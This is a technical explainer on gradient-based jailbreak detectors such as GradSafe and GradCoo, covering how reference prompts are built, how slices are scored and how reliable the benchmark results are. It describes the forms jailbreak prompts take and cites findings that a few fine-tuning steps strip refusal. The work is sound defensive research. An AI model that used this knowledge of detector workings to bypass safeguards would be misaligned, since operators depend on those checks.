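# Reference prompts for gradient-based jailbreak detection: how the sets are built and how far they can be trusted

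## What a gradient-based detector measures and why it needs reference prompts

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving a probability to every possible next token. Developers usually train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence, fraud or weapons. Some users try to get round this training. A jailbreak detector scores incoming prompts so that an operator can block suspicious ones before the model answers. Many detectors classify the text of the prompt, but a gradient-based detector examines how the model's internal weights would have to change for the model to comply. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector of this kind that needs a reference set of only four example prompts, two harmful and two safe.

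A harmful request is a plain request for something the model is trained to refuse, such as instructions for breaking into a house. A jailbreak prompt makes the same request in a form meant to prevent the refusal, such as dialogue in a story or an order to speak as a character without rules. Papers often blur this distinction. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and their harmful reference prompts include both a plain request, which is a single sentence asking for fake news, and a jailbreak, which is a long template that orders the model to add a second answer free of ethical limits. A detector that recognises plain requests may miss the same requests written as jailbreaks, so it matters which type a test contains.

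### Loss, gradient and cosine similarity

The loss measures how little probability the model gives to a particular reply. For a prompt $p$, a reply $r$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$L(p, r) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid p),$$

where $\pi_\theta(r \mid p)$ is the probability of the reply after the prompt. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.001 it is about 6.9. The detector does not wait for the model to write anything. It appends a short fixed reply, the paired response, and computes the loss on that. The paired response is usually "Sure".

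The gradient of the loss has one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, that weight's number is 2. A detector computes the gradient, as training does, but without using it to change the weights.

Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which turns the prompt into probabilities, and then a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the model's layers. Whoever runs the detector therefore needs the model's weights, not just an interface that returns text. For this reason, Xie and colleagues could not try their method on GPT-4. Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025) say that *SafeQuant*, a later gradient-based detector, cannot be used on GPT-4 or Claude. An operator could screen prompts for a closed model by running an open one alongside it, but the gradients would then reflect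 the open model's training.

Scoring a prompt takes fairly little compute, since it needs only one backward pass and no text generation (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*). *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026), whose detector uses the paired responses "Sure" and "Sorry", reports that the time to first token on Llama-2-7B rose from 86.60 to 99.89 milliseconds.

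Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, taken as vectors, point the same way:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, and (1, 2) and (−1, −2) have a similarity of −1. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a detector built on it compares only the directions of gradients.

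### Why harmful prompts give similar gradients

Xie and colleagues conjecture that when a prompt is harmful, the weight change that would make "Sure" more probable would undo the model's training to refuse. This could happen because of how the loss is calculated. To choose a token, the model computes a score for every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token reply, the derivative of the loss with respect to a candidate's score equals that candidate's probability, minus 1 if the candidate is the reply itself. A training step moves against the derivative, so it raises the score of "Sure" and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The direction of the change therefore depends on what the model would otherwise have written.

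A safety-trained model would normally refuse a harmful request, and its refusals tend to open in the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For nearly all such prompts, the gradient step therefore lowers the probability of "I" and raises that of "Sure". The model wouldn't have refused a request for a cake recipe, so there the step lowers the probability of whatever other openings it favours.

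Qi and colleagues also measured where in a reply safety training has its effect. They compared safety-trained models with versions without safety training, token by token, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Over harmful answers, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on, which suits a detector whose paired response is one word long. Models trained with newer methods may not follow this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts it as a description of current models, but its own training spreads the divergence over an assessment that the model writes before an explicit decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, reports a divergence on safety data that stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer. Neither result concerns gradients on "Sure", so it is unclear how well a one-word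 reply would work on such models.

A single gradient does not show whether a prompt is harmful. For Llama-2-7B, it is a list of about seven billion numbers, one per weight, and none is labeled "refusal". Safe prompts produce gradients too, unless the model already gives "Sure" a probability of 1. The gradient's size is not a reliable sign of harm either, because a harmless sum whose natural answer is "12" also makes "Sure" improbable and can produce a large gradient. The detector therefore needs a reference direction, which it gets from prompts that someone has already judged. GradSafe averages the gradients of its harmful reference prompts into an unsafe gradient reference and uses the safe prompts to find the parts of the model where the two kinds of gradient differ. It then scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the unsafe reference on those parts.

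### Benchmarks and metrics

Papers on this topic repeatedly use two benchmarks, ToxicChat and XSTest. According to Xie and colleagues, ToxicChat contains 10,166 toxicity-labeled prompts from real user conversations, including some jailbreaks, and is split evenly into training and test sets. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts, and is designed to show whether a system mistakes harmless prompts for harmful ones.

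A detector outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. GradSafe had a precision of 0.753 and a recall of 0.667 on ToxicChat, which gives an F1 of 0.707. Chiniya and colleagues count 366 harmful and 4,717 benign prompts in the test half, so these figures correspond to about 244 harmful prompts caught and 80 benign prompts flagged, a false positive rate of 1.7%.

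Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 4%.

ROC-AUC and AUPRC summarise performance over all thresholds. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and random ranking gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level is the share of harmful prompts in the data, which is 0.444 on XSTest and 0.072 on ToxicChat. GradSafe's AUPRC of 0.755 on ToxicChat is therefore stronger than it looks next to its 0.936 on XSTest. Some papers also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 10%, which is closer to what an operator has to decide.

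### What the GradSafe ablations support

Xie and colleagues ran two ablations on XSTest, each changing one component of the system to measure the effect. One varied the paired response, and the other replaced the chat version of Llama-2 with the pretrained version, which has had no safety training.

| Model | Paired response | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | "Sure" | 0.936 |
| Llama-2 chat | "I'm sorry" | 0.914 |
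| Llama-2 chat | "I" | 0.687 |
| Llama-2 pretrained | "Sure" | 0.574 |
| Random ranking | none | 0.444 |

The drop from 0.936 to 0.574 is good evidence that the signal depends on what the model learned after pretraining. It does not isolate the effect of refusal training, because Llama-2's chat version also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A cleaner comparison would use a chat model trained only to be helpful. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found a similar dependence in a different task, tracing a model's bad behaviour back to its training data. The ROC-AUC of a gradient signal in that task fell from 0.865 on a fine-tuned Mistral model to 0.431 on the same model before fine-tuning.

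Safety training does not guarantee a usable signal either. Sheta and colleagues rebuilt GradSafe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on jailbreaks spread over several turns. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations. Chiniya and colleagues report that their two-response detector reached an F1 of 0.89 on XSTest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family, so the weak results on Qwen2.5 may be due to that particular model or to the harder test.

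The results for different paired responses are harder to interpret. Pairing prompts with "I'm sorry" works almost as well as pairing them with "Sure", even though a gradient step that makes "I'm sorry" more probable after a harmful request would, if anything, strengthen the refusal. Xie and colleagues expected this result because they think either an explicit acceptance or an explicit rejection activates the relevant parameters. This claim is broader than the one about undoing safety training, and it fits the results better but is less specific about the mechanism.

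They treat "I" as a neutral reply, and its low score as confirmation that a neutral reply fails to activate those parameters. But Llama-2 begins most of its refusals with "I". If "I" already has a probability near 1 after a harmful request, the loss is close to zero, and the cosine similarity depends on the direction of a very small gradient. The low score may reflect this rather than neutrality. A better control would be a word that opens neither an acceptance nor a refusal, such as "Table". By the arithmetic above, "Table" would also take probability away from "I" after every harmful request, and it might separate harmful from safe prompts quite well. If it did, the detector would be picking up the model's upcoming refusal, and the compliant meaning of "Sure" would matter little. Padakandla and colleagues repeat the explanation that harmful prompts conflict with safety training, and argue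 that any common affirmative reply would work. Their suggestion covers only affirmative replies, so it doesn't rule out this possibility.

XSTest also limits the ablations, because its prompts are short and mostly direct requests. The results are evidence about harmful requests but provide little evidence about jailbreak prompts.

The ablations do not test whether the update would actually cause the model to stop refusing. The closest evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful test instructions that the model obeyed had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The loss and the gradient were largest on the first tokens of the answers. Updates of roughly the kind GradSafe computes can therefore remove refusal, although the updates in this experiment were computed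 from whole answers, not from "Sure" alone.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals were concentrated in few directions. The leading direction held 49% of the measured total, against 27% for answers to science questions. This fits the explanation and agrees with the good result for "I'm sorry", but they measured it on a checkpoint that had not yet gone through their safety training, and refusals resemble one another in wording anyway. They also found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could destroy refusal, about as badly when the examples' gradients conflicted little with safety training as when they conflicted strongly. This limits the explanation, because an update can evidently break refusal without pointing directly against it.

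GradSafe's evidence also doesn't fully support its name for the parts of the model it compares, "safety-critical parameters". Xie and colleagues selected them because gradients there separate harmful from safe prompts, but weights can be useful for detecting harmful prompts without producing the refusal, and the paper did not test whether the model needs these ones to refuse. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on parameters chosen by their own measure, which estimates each weight's effect on the safety of the model's answers. Adding noise to the top 1% in Llama3-8B raised the success rate of attacks from 15.3% to 59.1%. Adding noise to the same number of weights chosen by older measures, some based on the gradient of the loss, raised it to at most 37.6%, and to randomly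 chosen weights, to 15.6%. This comparison does not refute GradSafe's selection, because the older measures rank weights mainly by size of effect, whereas GradSafe looks for gradients that agree in direction.

### Four kinds of prompt set

Building and evaluating a detector can involve four sets of prompts. The reference set provides the gradients that the detector compares with those of new prompts. The labelled training set is usually much larger and is used to fit a classifier. Padakandla and colleagues, for example, train one on 80% of their attack data and test it on the rest. The calibration set is used to choose the threshold, and the test set is used to estimate how the finished detector will perform on new prompts.

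Treating a training set as a reference set leads to unfair comparisons. A classifier trained on hundreds of examples of one attack should detect that attack better than a detector with four general reference prompts, but its advantage may come from the examples rather than from a better use of gradients. Overlap between reference and test prompts inflates results more directly, because the detector then compares a prompt with an average that includes it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) avoided this overlap in its re-run of GradSafe by keeping the four reference prompts separate from all training and test data.

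Calibration is easier to get wrong. Chiniya and colleagues say in one place that they chose their thresholds on curves derived from their 20 reference prompts, and in another that the curves came from ToxicChat and XSTest, the benchmarks on which they report results. If they used the benchmarks, the thresholds were fitted to the test labels and the reported F1 scores are probably too high. If they used the reference prompts, the thresholds may let attacks through. Each harmful reference prompt is part of the average it is compared with, so it scores higher than a new attack will, and a threshold chosen on such prompts tends to be too high. For example, if ten harmful reference prompts had gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, to their average, while a new prompt whose gradient was at right angles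 to all ten would score 0. Real harmful prompts have more in common than this, so the distortion is smaller, but it is in the same direction.

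## How reference prompts are turned into a detector

GradSafe builds its detector once from four reference prompts and reuses it for every incoming prompt. The set contains the fake-news request, the jailbreak template and two safe prompts, which ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. Xie and colleagues kept the set small so that the detector would not depend on the kind of prompts in their test data.

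### Choosing slices and scoring prompts

Xie and colleagues pair each reference prompt with "Sure" and compute the gradient for the model's weight matrices. They split each gradient matrix into its rows and, separately, into its columns, because earlier work had found that linguistic ability depends on particular dimensions of the weight matrices. Llama-2-7B has 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, for a total of 2,498,560 parameter slices. These totals match the seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so the count apparently leaves out the embedding table and the output layer. Each slice holds 4,096 or 11,008 numbers, and each weight's gradient appears in one row slice and one column slice.

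Let $g_i(p)$ be the gradient on slice $i$ for prompt $p$, $U$ the set of harmful reference prompts and $V$ the set of safe ones. The procedure starts with the average harmful gradient on each slice:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} g_i(u).$$

These averages form the unsafe gradient reference. They use the raw gradients, so a prompt with a longer gradient pulls the average further towards itself. Next, the procedure measures how closely each kind of reference prompt matches the average, and takes the difference:

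$$a_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\cos\big(g_i(u), \bar g_i\big), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\cos\big(g_i(v), \bar g_i\big), \qquad \Delta_i = a_i - b_i.$$

The difference $\Delta_i$ is the similarity gap. GradSafe treats slices with a gap above 1 as safety-critical parameters and stores the reference only for those. In Llama-2-7B, 11.78% of rows and 3.53% of columns qualify, or about 200,000 slices (8% of the total).

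If $C$ is the set of selected slices, a new prompt's score is its mean cosine similarity with the reference over that set:

$$s(p) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\cos\big(g_i(p), \bar g_i\big).$$

GradSafe flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

The arithmetic is easy to follow on three invented slices of two numbers each.

| Slice | Harmful gradients | Average | Safe gradients | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | Gap |
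|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3), (4, −3) | (4, 0) | (−3, 4), (−4, 3) | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1), (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (4, −3), (1, 0) | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | (2, 0), (4, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −2) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Slices 1 and 2 qualify. On slice 3 the harmful prompts' gradients point in exactly the same direction, but the gap is exactly 1 and must be above 1, so GradSafe drops the slice. Suppose a new prompt has the gradients (3, 4), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on the three slices. Its cosine similarities with the reference are 0.6, 0 and −1. GradSafe averages only the first two, which gives a score of 0.3, and flags the prompt.

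### What a gap above 1 implies

A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so $a_i$ is at most 1, and a gap above 1 requires $b_i$ to be negative. On every selected slice, the gradients of the safe reference prompts must therefore point away from the harmful average, on average. Being unrelated to it is not enough, as slice 3 shows. A single safe prompt's gradient can still be unrelated, like (1, 0) on slice 2, if the other points away strongly enough.

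The safe prompts therefore affect the detector even though their gradients are not part of the unsafe gradient reference. If the second safe prompt had the gradient (−3, 4) on slice 3 and the harmful prompts stayed the same, the gap there would rise to 1.3 and GradSafe would keep the slice. The new prompt's score would be the mean of 0.6, 0 and −1, or about −0.13, and the prompt would pass. In practice this influence may be small, since Xie and colleagues found that using other safe prompts hardly changed the AUPRC on XSTest. Either GradSafe selects mostly the same slices whichever ordinary requests it uses, or many different selections work about equally well.

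The rule is less strict about agreement among the harmful prompts, because each prompt's gradient is part of the average it is compared with. If two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with their average. A slice on which the two harmful prompts have nothing in common can therefore qualify if $b_i$ is below −0.29. With ten such gradients, the similarity falls to 0.32, so the same gap of 1 becomes a stricter test as the set grows.

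It may seem odd that so many slices qualify, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The form of the gradient offers a likely explanation. A weight matrix multiplies an input vector $x$. At a single token position, the gradient for the matrix is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. Row $i$ of this gradient is $\delta_i x$, so for two prompts with inputs $x$ and $x'$,

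$$\cos(\delta_i x, \delta'_i x') = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i \delta'_i)\,\cos(x, x').$$

If the two inputs are similar, the result is strongly positive or strongly negative, depending only on whether $\delta_i$ and $\delta'_i$ have the same sign. A sign change in one number is therefore enough to make a safe prompt's gradient point away from the harmful average on a whole row of 4,096 weights. For columns, the sign depends on one entry of the input, and the size depends on the similarity between $\delta$ and $\delta'$.

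The real gradient sums such terms over all token positions, so the formula is exact only when one position dominates. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the gaps they report fit it. The gap is above 0.5 on 56.47% of rows and 72.57% of columns, and above 1.5 on 1.24% of rows and 0.19% of columns. The gaps on rows are more spread out, as expected if a change of sign can turn a large positive cosine into a large negative one.

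Selecting slices also risks overfitting. The method uses four prompts to choose among 2.5 million slices, so some slices will separate these four for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a difference between news and recipes. It's impossible to tell from the reference prompts alone how many slices are like this, so the evidence for the selection has to come from results on new prompts.

### The 2024 results

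Xie and colleagues used ToxicChat and XSTest to compare the detector with commercial moderation services, two chat models asked directly whether a prompt was safe, and Llama Guard. Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2-7B that Meta fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 prompts and responses to classify content as safe or unsafe. The chat models gave only yes-or-no answers, so they have an F1 score but no AUPRC.

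| Detector | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2 chat, asked directly | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |

GradSafe beat Llama Guard on both benchmarks, ToxicChat and XSTest, using four examples instead of thousands. The comparison with Llama-2 chat is more informative because GradSafe uses the same weights. When asked directly, Llama-2 caught 82% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, but only 24% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. GradSafe, using Llama-2's gradients, caught 67% of the harmful prompts, and 75% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. The model evidently contains information about harm that its answers don't convey well. GPT-4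 did better than GradSafe on XSTest's short questions. All of these comparisons are with models from 2023.

The F1 figures depend on the cut-off of 0.25. Xie and colleagues used it on both benchmarks without describing a calibration set for choosing it. The cut-off is also specific to one model and one implementation. Sheta and colleagues rebuilt the detector on Llama 3.1 and computed the loss over the whole suffix after the prompt, which includes a separator marker as well as "Sure". They got the best F1 on their synthetic conversations with a cut-off of 0.0205, about a twelfth of the original.

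To test whether slice selection helps, Xie and colleagues joined all the gradients into one long vector and computed a single cosine similarity. On ToxicChat, AUPRC fell from 0.755 to 0.633 and F1 from 0.707 to 0.631. The average gradient from the harmful prompts, used without safe prompts or slice selection, still did about as well as Llama Guard on AUPRC. GradSafe-Adapt, which fits a classifier to the cosine similarities using labelled data, also performed worse without selection.

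This ablation changes two things at once, however. GradSafe gives every selected slice the same weight. In a single cosine similarity over non-overlapping slices, such as all the rows, each slice has a weight proportional to the product of its two gradient lengths:

$$\cos(g, \bar g) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar g_i\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \bar g\rVert}\,\cos(g_i, \bar g_i).$$

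A few slices with very large gradients can dominate this sum. The loss of 0.12 in AUPRC may come from the missing selection, the unequal weights, or both. Testing a third version that averaged the cosine similarities over all 2.5 million slices would have separated the two effects.

GradSafe did less well in a later test on another type of model. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* applied it to LLaVA, which accepts images as well as text, and measured a ROC-AUC of 0.85 overall and 0.68 on FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful text into an image. Two simple detectors that measured how far LLaVA's internal activations lay from those of 414 benign examples reached 0.96 and 0.99 overall. They did better partly because the test's benign prompts came from the same dataset as the 414 examples, so a detector could do well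 just by recognising that dataset.

### GradCoo: the same prompts without signs

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, kept GradSafe's four reference prompts and the paired response "Sure", but changed how the detector compares gradients. They object that cosine similarity has a "directional bias". For example, the gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4) are large on the same weights, but their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value. If both came from harmful prompts, GradSafe would treat them as opposites. They illustrate this with a schematic drawing and do not measure how often it occurs.

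Their detector, GradCoo, averages the gradients of the two harmful prompts into an unsafe reference and those of the two safe prompts into a safe reference. It then divides the model into components, such as attention heads and MLPs (the feed-forward part of each layer). Within each component $c$, it scales the gradient by its standard deviation and drops the signs:

$$\tilde g^{\,c} = \left|\frac{g^c}{\sigma(g^c)}\right|.$$

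GradCoo treats a new prompt's gradient in the same way and takes its dot product with each reference. Writing $\tilde g_p^{\,c}$, $\tilde g_u^{\,c}$ and $\tilde g_s^{\,c}$ for the prompt, the unsafe reference and the safe reference, the score of a component is

$$s^c = \frac{\tilde g_p^{\,c}\cdot \tilde g_u^{\,c}}{\tilde g_p^{\,c}\cdot \tilde g_u^{\,c} + \tilde g_p^{\,c}\cdot \tilde g_s^{\,c}},$$

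and the prompt's score is the mean over all components. If a component's unsafe reference is (2, 1), its safe reference (1, 2) and the new prompt's gradient (3, 1), the dot products are 7 and 5 and the score is 7/12, or about 0.58. A score of 0.5 means that the prompt resembles both references equally.

GradCoo does not select slices, so it uses its safe prompts differently from GradSafe, as a second reference. It needs one because gradients without signs are all somewhat similar. Two long lists of independent, normally distributed numbers have a cosine similarity near 0, but the cosine similarity of their absolute values is about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. Similarity to the unsafe reference would therefore be high for almost any prompt, so the useful information is whether the prompt is more similar to the unsafe reference or the safe one.

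GradCoo reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, compared with GradSafe's 0.755 and 0.936. On ToxicChat, its recall was higher (0.779 versus 0.667) and its precision slightly lower (0.714 versus 0.753). Yang and colleagues took GradSafe's figures from its original paper and reported no confidence intervals. The 0.019 improvement on XSTest is less than half the standard deviation of 0.042 that Xie and colleagues found when they drew different pairs of harmful reference prompts.

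The exact wording of the paired response mattered little. Six affirmative replies, from "Yes" to whole sentences offering help, gave AUPRCs between 0.940 and 0.960 on XSTest. This supports Padakandla and colleagues' view that any common affirmative reply would work, at least for GradCoo.

### Why one method needs the sign and the other discards it

Yang and colleagues removed each of their two corrections in turn and measured the AUPRC on XSTest, where random ranking gives 0.444.

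| GradCoo version | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.955 |
| Without normalisation | 0.571 |
| With signs kept | 0.575 |
| Without either correction | 0.585 |

The ablation result appears at first to conflict with GradSafe, which keeps the signs and reaches 0.936 on the same benchmark with the same reference prompts. If signs were as misleading as the ablation suggests, GradSafe should fail too.

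The conflict probably comes from the scoring formulas. GradCoo's ratio makes sense only if both dot products are positive. If their signs are kept, the products can have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the denominator. For example, if the product is 0.5 with the unsafe reference and −0.4 with the safe one, the score is 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the safe product drops to −0.6, the score becomes −5, although the prompt has moved further from the safe reference and should count as more harmful. Such cancellation is plausible because GradSafe found about 200,000 slices on which the safe gradients point away from the harmful average. The low AUPRC may therefore show only that this ratio can't handle signed numbers.

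GradSafe needs signed gradients when its gap threshold is 1. The cosine similarity of two vectors without negative entries lies between 0 and 1, so the gap could never exceed 1 and the method would select no slices. Each method's treatment of signs thus follows from its own formula, and neither paper compares signed and unsigned gradients on equal terms. Such a comparison could score signed gradients by the difference of the two similarities instead of the ratio, or run GradSafe on absolute values with a lower gap threshold.

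The fall without normalisation is harder to understand. The new prompt's own scale cancels out of the ratio, so dividing by the standard deviation only changes the size of the two references relative to each other. This cannot change how a single component ranks prompts, because the score always rises with the ratio of the unsafe product to the safe product. It only changes how much each component contributes to the mean. A drop from 0.955 to 0.571, more than two-thirds of the way to random ranking, seems too large for that to explain. A numerical problem, such as very small products rounding to zero, could also be responsible. All three reduced versions have the same F1, 0.685, which makes a shared technical cause more likely.

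Some evidence suggests that unsigned gradients carry information that GradSafe misses. Yang and colleagues report that, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GradCoo improved F1 on XSTest by 11.5 points over asking the model directly. Sheta and colleagues found GradSafe's scores to be nearly random on the same model, but they used harder, multi-turn attacks, and nobody has run both methods on the same conversations. GradCoo gave no clear benefit on Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

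### Gradient-Controlled Decoding: two paired responses

Chiniya and colleagues returned to GradSafe's slices and cosine similarities but computed two scores for each prompt, one with the paired response "Sure" and one with "Sorry". Each response has its own unsafe gradient reference. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

$$s_{\text{Sure}}(p) > t_{\text{Sure}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{Sorry}}(p) > t_{\text{Sorry}}.$$

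The reference set contains the ten harmful and ten safe prompts that Xie and colleagues wrote with ChatGPT's help for an ablation. When the detector flags a prompt, the system starts the reply with the beginning of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't", and lets the model continue from there. The model may not continue refusing.

Chiniya and colleagues say that their method produces 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe at similar recall. Their results on the two benchmarks with benign prompts conflict. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall and the number of prompts in each benchmark.

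| Benchmark | Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 95.0% | 12.8% |
| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 91.0% | 6.0% |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 66.4% | 1.7% |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 72.7% | 2.7% |

The paper's rates are lower, for example 7.11% and 3.33% on XSTest, because they divide wrongly flagged prompts by all prompts, including the harmful ones. On XSTest, false positives fell from 32 to 15 of the 250 safe prompts, about the reduction claimed. On ToxicChat, they rose from about 79 to 129. The third benchmark, AdvBench, contains only harmful prompts (520), so every detector has 100% precision and no false positives there. It measures only recall, which was 99.2% for GradSafe and 99.8% for the new method.

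The main results give Llama-2-7B an F1 of 69.9% on ToxicChat. A separate set of results for individual models gives it 82.6%, but the two scores are not comparable. The precision, recall and false positive figures in the separate set are consistent with a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them harmful. Harmful prompts would then make up 36% of the sample, compared with 7% of the full test set, and a higher share of harmful prompts raises precision even if the detector is no better.

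The rise in both recall and false positives on ToxicChat also raises doubts about what the second response contributes. With the same reference prompts and the same threshold for "Sure", requiring a high score for "Sorry" as well can only remove flags, so it cannot increase recall or false positives. Chiniya and colleagues attribute the extra false positives to a "broader detection space", but a second condition can only narrow that space. They also credit the two-response design with catching several questions with an explicit intention to kill someone that GradSafe missed, but "Sorry" can't have caught a prompt that "Sure" missed.

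The larger reference set or the changed thresholds must explain at least part of the differences. On XSTest, recall and false positives both fell, which is consistent with adding a second condition, but a higher threshold on "Sure" alone would have the same effect. Chiniya and colleagues did not report a run with only "Sure" on their own twenty prompts, which would have isolated the contribution of "Sorry".

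## How many reference prompts are enough

A larger reference set does not increase the computation needed to score a prompt, because the detector stores only the average of the harmful gradients. Finding and labelling more prompts does take extra work, which is worthwhile only if it improves detection. Chiniya and colleagues use ten harmful prompts and did not test how the size of the set affects their own detector. They reprint the results of an experiment that Xie and colleagues ran on GradSafe.

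### Draws from a pool of ten

Xie and colleagues started from a pool of ten harmful and ten safe prompts. In one series of runs they drew harmful prompts from the pool at random and kept the two default safe prompts. In another they drew safe prompts and kept the default harmful pair. They repeated each draw ten times and measured the AUPRC on XSTest, with these means and standard deviations:

| Prompts drawn from the pool | Two | Five | Ten |
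|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.911 ± 0.042 | 0.928 ± 0.022 | 0.932 |
| Safe | 0.934 ± 0.002 | 0.935 ± 0.001 | 0.934 |

They conclude that more harmful prompts make the detector better and steadier, because these prompts are used both to select slices and to build the unsafe gradient reference. Safe prompts are used only for the selection, which would explain why changing them has little effect.

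The evidence for the higher mean is weak. The standard error of a mean over ten draws is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.013 for pairs and 0.007 for sets of five. The two means differ by 0.017, with a standard error of 0.015, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The smaller spread is partly a result of the small pool. Ten prompts drawn from ten are always the same set, so the last column has no standard deviation at all. Sets of five overlap heavily. Two of them share 2.5 prompts on average, whereas two random pairs share only 0.4. Suppose that each prompt made its own separate contribution to the AUPRC, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the result for a set were the mean of its prompts' contributions. For draws of $n$ prompts from a pool of $N$, the standard deviation would then be

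$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

With $N = 10$, the formula predicts that the spread will halve from 0.042 with two prompts to 0.021 with five, almost exactly as observed. The second square root accounts for the limited pool. Without it, the spread would be about 0.045 for pairs, 0.030 for sets of five and 0.02 for sets of ten. These are rough estimates because AUPRC isn't really additive across prompts, but someone who writes ten new harmful prompts should expect the result to vary more than the table suggests.

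The ten harmful prompts also contain fewer than ten distinct requests, because one repeats the fake-news request with a long storyteller role in front of it.

A standard deviation also does not show whether most pairs are mediocre or a few are bad. Nine pairs at 0.924 and one at 0.791 would give the reported mean and spread, and so would ten pairs scattered more evenly. Testing all 45 possible pairs would settle this, and it would need no more gradient computations on the test prompts than testing one. For a set $S$ of harmful reference prompts with gradients $g_u$ on some slice, the cosine similarity of a new gradient $g$ with the average is

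$$\cos(g, \bar g_S) = \frac{\sum_{u \in S} g \cdot g_u}{\lVert g \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{u,v \in S} g_u \cdot g_v}}.$$

The right-hand side contains only dot products and the length of $g$. An experimenter who saved these values for each test prompt and each of the ten references could calculate the result for every pair of references and all 252 sets of five.

The result for safe prompts is narrower. The safe pool contains ordinary requests, such as a pasta recipe and a guide to training a dog, so adding one or two more of the same kind was unlikely to change much. Chiniya and colleagues recommend adding harmless questions about health or law to reduce false alarms, but the experiment included no such questions. It also varied the safe prompts only alongside the default harmful pair.

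### What a result from one pair can support

GradSafe's published AUPRC of 0.936 on XSTest comes from its default pair of harmful prompts, which did better than the average random pair and better than all ten prompts together. The default pair scored only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so it is not an outlier. Xie and colleagues took one prompt from earlier work and adapted the other from a public collection of jailbreaks, and they do not describe comparing pairs before choosing. Even so, anyone who builds the detector from two other prompts of this kind should expect an AUPRC of about 0.91.

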